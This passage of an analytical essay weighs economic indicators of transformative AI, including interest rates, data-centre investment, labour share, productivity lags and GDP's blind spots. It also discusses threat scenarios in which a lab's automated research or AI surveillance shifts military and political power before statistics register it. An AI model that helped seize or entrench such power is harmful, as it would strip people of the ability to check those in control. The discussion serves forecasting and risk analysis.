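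If impatience is 1% and the multiplier is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Korinek and colleagues leave this link between growth and interest rates out of their model, and think including it could raise the return on capital substantially. Interest rates are useful evidence because investors lose money when they are wrong. But investors can all be wrong at the same time, and government debt also affects rates. Fear of a catastrophe could also raise rates, since people who doubt they will survive may not save for the future.

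Investment and data-centre electricity use should also rise early, because companies have to build the machines before they can use them. These increases would strongly suggest that someone expects a transformation, but they would be poor evidence that it will happen. A data centre uses about as much power whether its AI designs medicines or writes spam, and China has invested around 40% of its GDP for years without explosive growth.

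The labour share has reached a record low, but it has been falling for decades. The Tribune reports that 53.0% is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, and that real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the year, about half as fast as productivity. *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (Common Dreams, 2026) uses a broader measure, on which workers received 49.6% of national income in the same quarter and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929. Common Dreams, an advocacy outlet, also blames weaker unions, globalisation and corporate consolidation, which all came before AI agents. The speed of any further fall would therefore be more informative than another record. The share falls by about 15 percentage points by 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and by about 4 in its substantial one.

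Productivity figures are likely to move last because firms need time to redesign their work, a delay known as the J-curve. Syverson notes that, with some earlier technologies, statistics may have understated productivity for well over a decade.

Small changes are also hard to detect. If random variation moves yearly productivity growth by about 1.3 percentage points, it would take about 27 years to distinguish a lasting gain of half a point from chance with reasonable confidence, but less than two years for a gain of 2 points. We may never know exactly how much automated correspondence added to growth, but a lasting jump to the thresholds in the table would be easy to detect.

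### Objections to judging by GDP

GDP misses both free digital services and personalised services that get better without costing more, according to Coyle and Poquiz, as summarised by Agrawal and colleagues. Suppose a family pays a tutor $40 an hour for 100 hours a year, then switches to an equally good AI tutor that is free. If the family spends the $4,000 it saves on something else, GDP stays the same, even though the family now has both the lessons and the other purchase.

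GDP's omission of free benefits is a serious problem for measuring a moderate gain, but it could hardly hide one as large as an industrial revolution. If GDP grew by 3% a year while people's true consumption grew by 10%, the missing benefits after ten years would be almost as large as the whole measured economy. Housing, food, transport and medical care take up most of a family's budget, and people would probably notice if they became free. Economists can also measure some of the missing value directly by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free service for a month. Coyle and Poquiz also recommend broader measures of welfare and faster data collection.

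GDP can overstate the benefits of AI as well as understate them. Building a data centre adds to GDP as investment even if nobody finds a good use for it, and GDP does not subtract the damage from its emissions.

Another objection is that the events that matter most could happen before growth accelerates. Daniel Kokotajlo argues this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), where he is most interested in the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. For example, a company might automate its own research in January and have a system far ahead of its rivals' by summer. If a government used that system to disable another country's defences in the autumn, that year's GDP figures might still show 3% growth.

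One reply to Kokotajlo's argument is that less capable systems would probably make a great deal of money first. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year, because AI slightly worse than the most powerful kind would already be very useful. This reply is weaker if developers improve AI much faster than other firms can adopt it, or if one keeps its best system for its own research. Kokotajlo's argument is a strong reason not to rely on GDP as a warning, but it doesn't make GDP a bad measure of whether the economy has changed.

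Some respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey argued that American GDP might no longer be a relevant measure in a sufficiently changed world. It is unclear whether GDP would include production in space, and some respondents thought the United States might no longer exist.

### A transformation outside the economy

Nuclear weapons show that a change in power can have little to do with economic output. The Manhattan Project cost about 1% of one year's American GDP, yet it permanently changed how the strongest countries threaten and restrain each other.

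AI could cause a similar change by making it cheaper to control people. Governments have always needed the cooperation of many clerks, police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders or do a bad job. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch about 16 million, and much of their work was opening letters, transcribing calls and keeping files. If software could read one person's messages for a cent a day, watching 50 million people would cost about $180 million a year, a tiny part of a national budget.

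Central control might also become more efficient. Economists have long argued that markets outperform central planning because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could collect and use this local knowledge well enough to give central planning the advantage. Whoever controlled the AI would then have much more power over the economy, even if total output hardly changed.

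No official statistic measures such a shift, but several observations would be evidence of one:

- *Military advantage.* One country repeatedly defeats forces with similar budgets, or learns to find the submarines and mobile missiles that its rivals rely on for deterrence.
- *Fewer people needed to govern.* A state keeps or extends its control while employing far fewer officials, police officers and soldiers.
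- *Dependence on AI suppliers.* Governments can no longer run their armies, courts or tax systems without a few AI companies, and cannot replace those companies.
- *Less dependence on workers.* Most public revenue comes from the owners of AI and other capital, so strikes and the loss of taxpayers matter less to those in power.

The change would also have to last. An army that is ahead one year may lose its lead the next if rivals copy its software. Stronger evidence would be a lead that survived several years of determined attempts to catch up, or a government that opponents could no longer remove by elections, strikes or revolt. States publish their GDP every quarter but keep their best weapons and surveillance secret, so outsiders might learn of either change very late.
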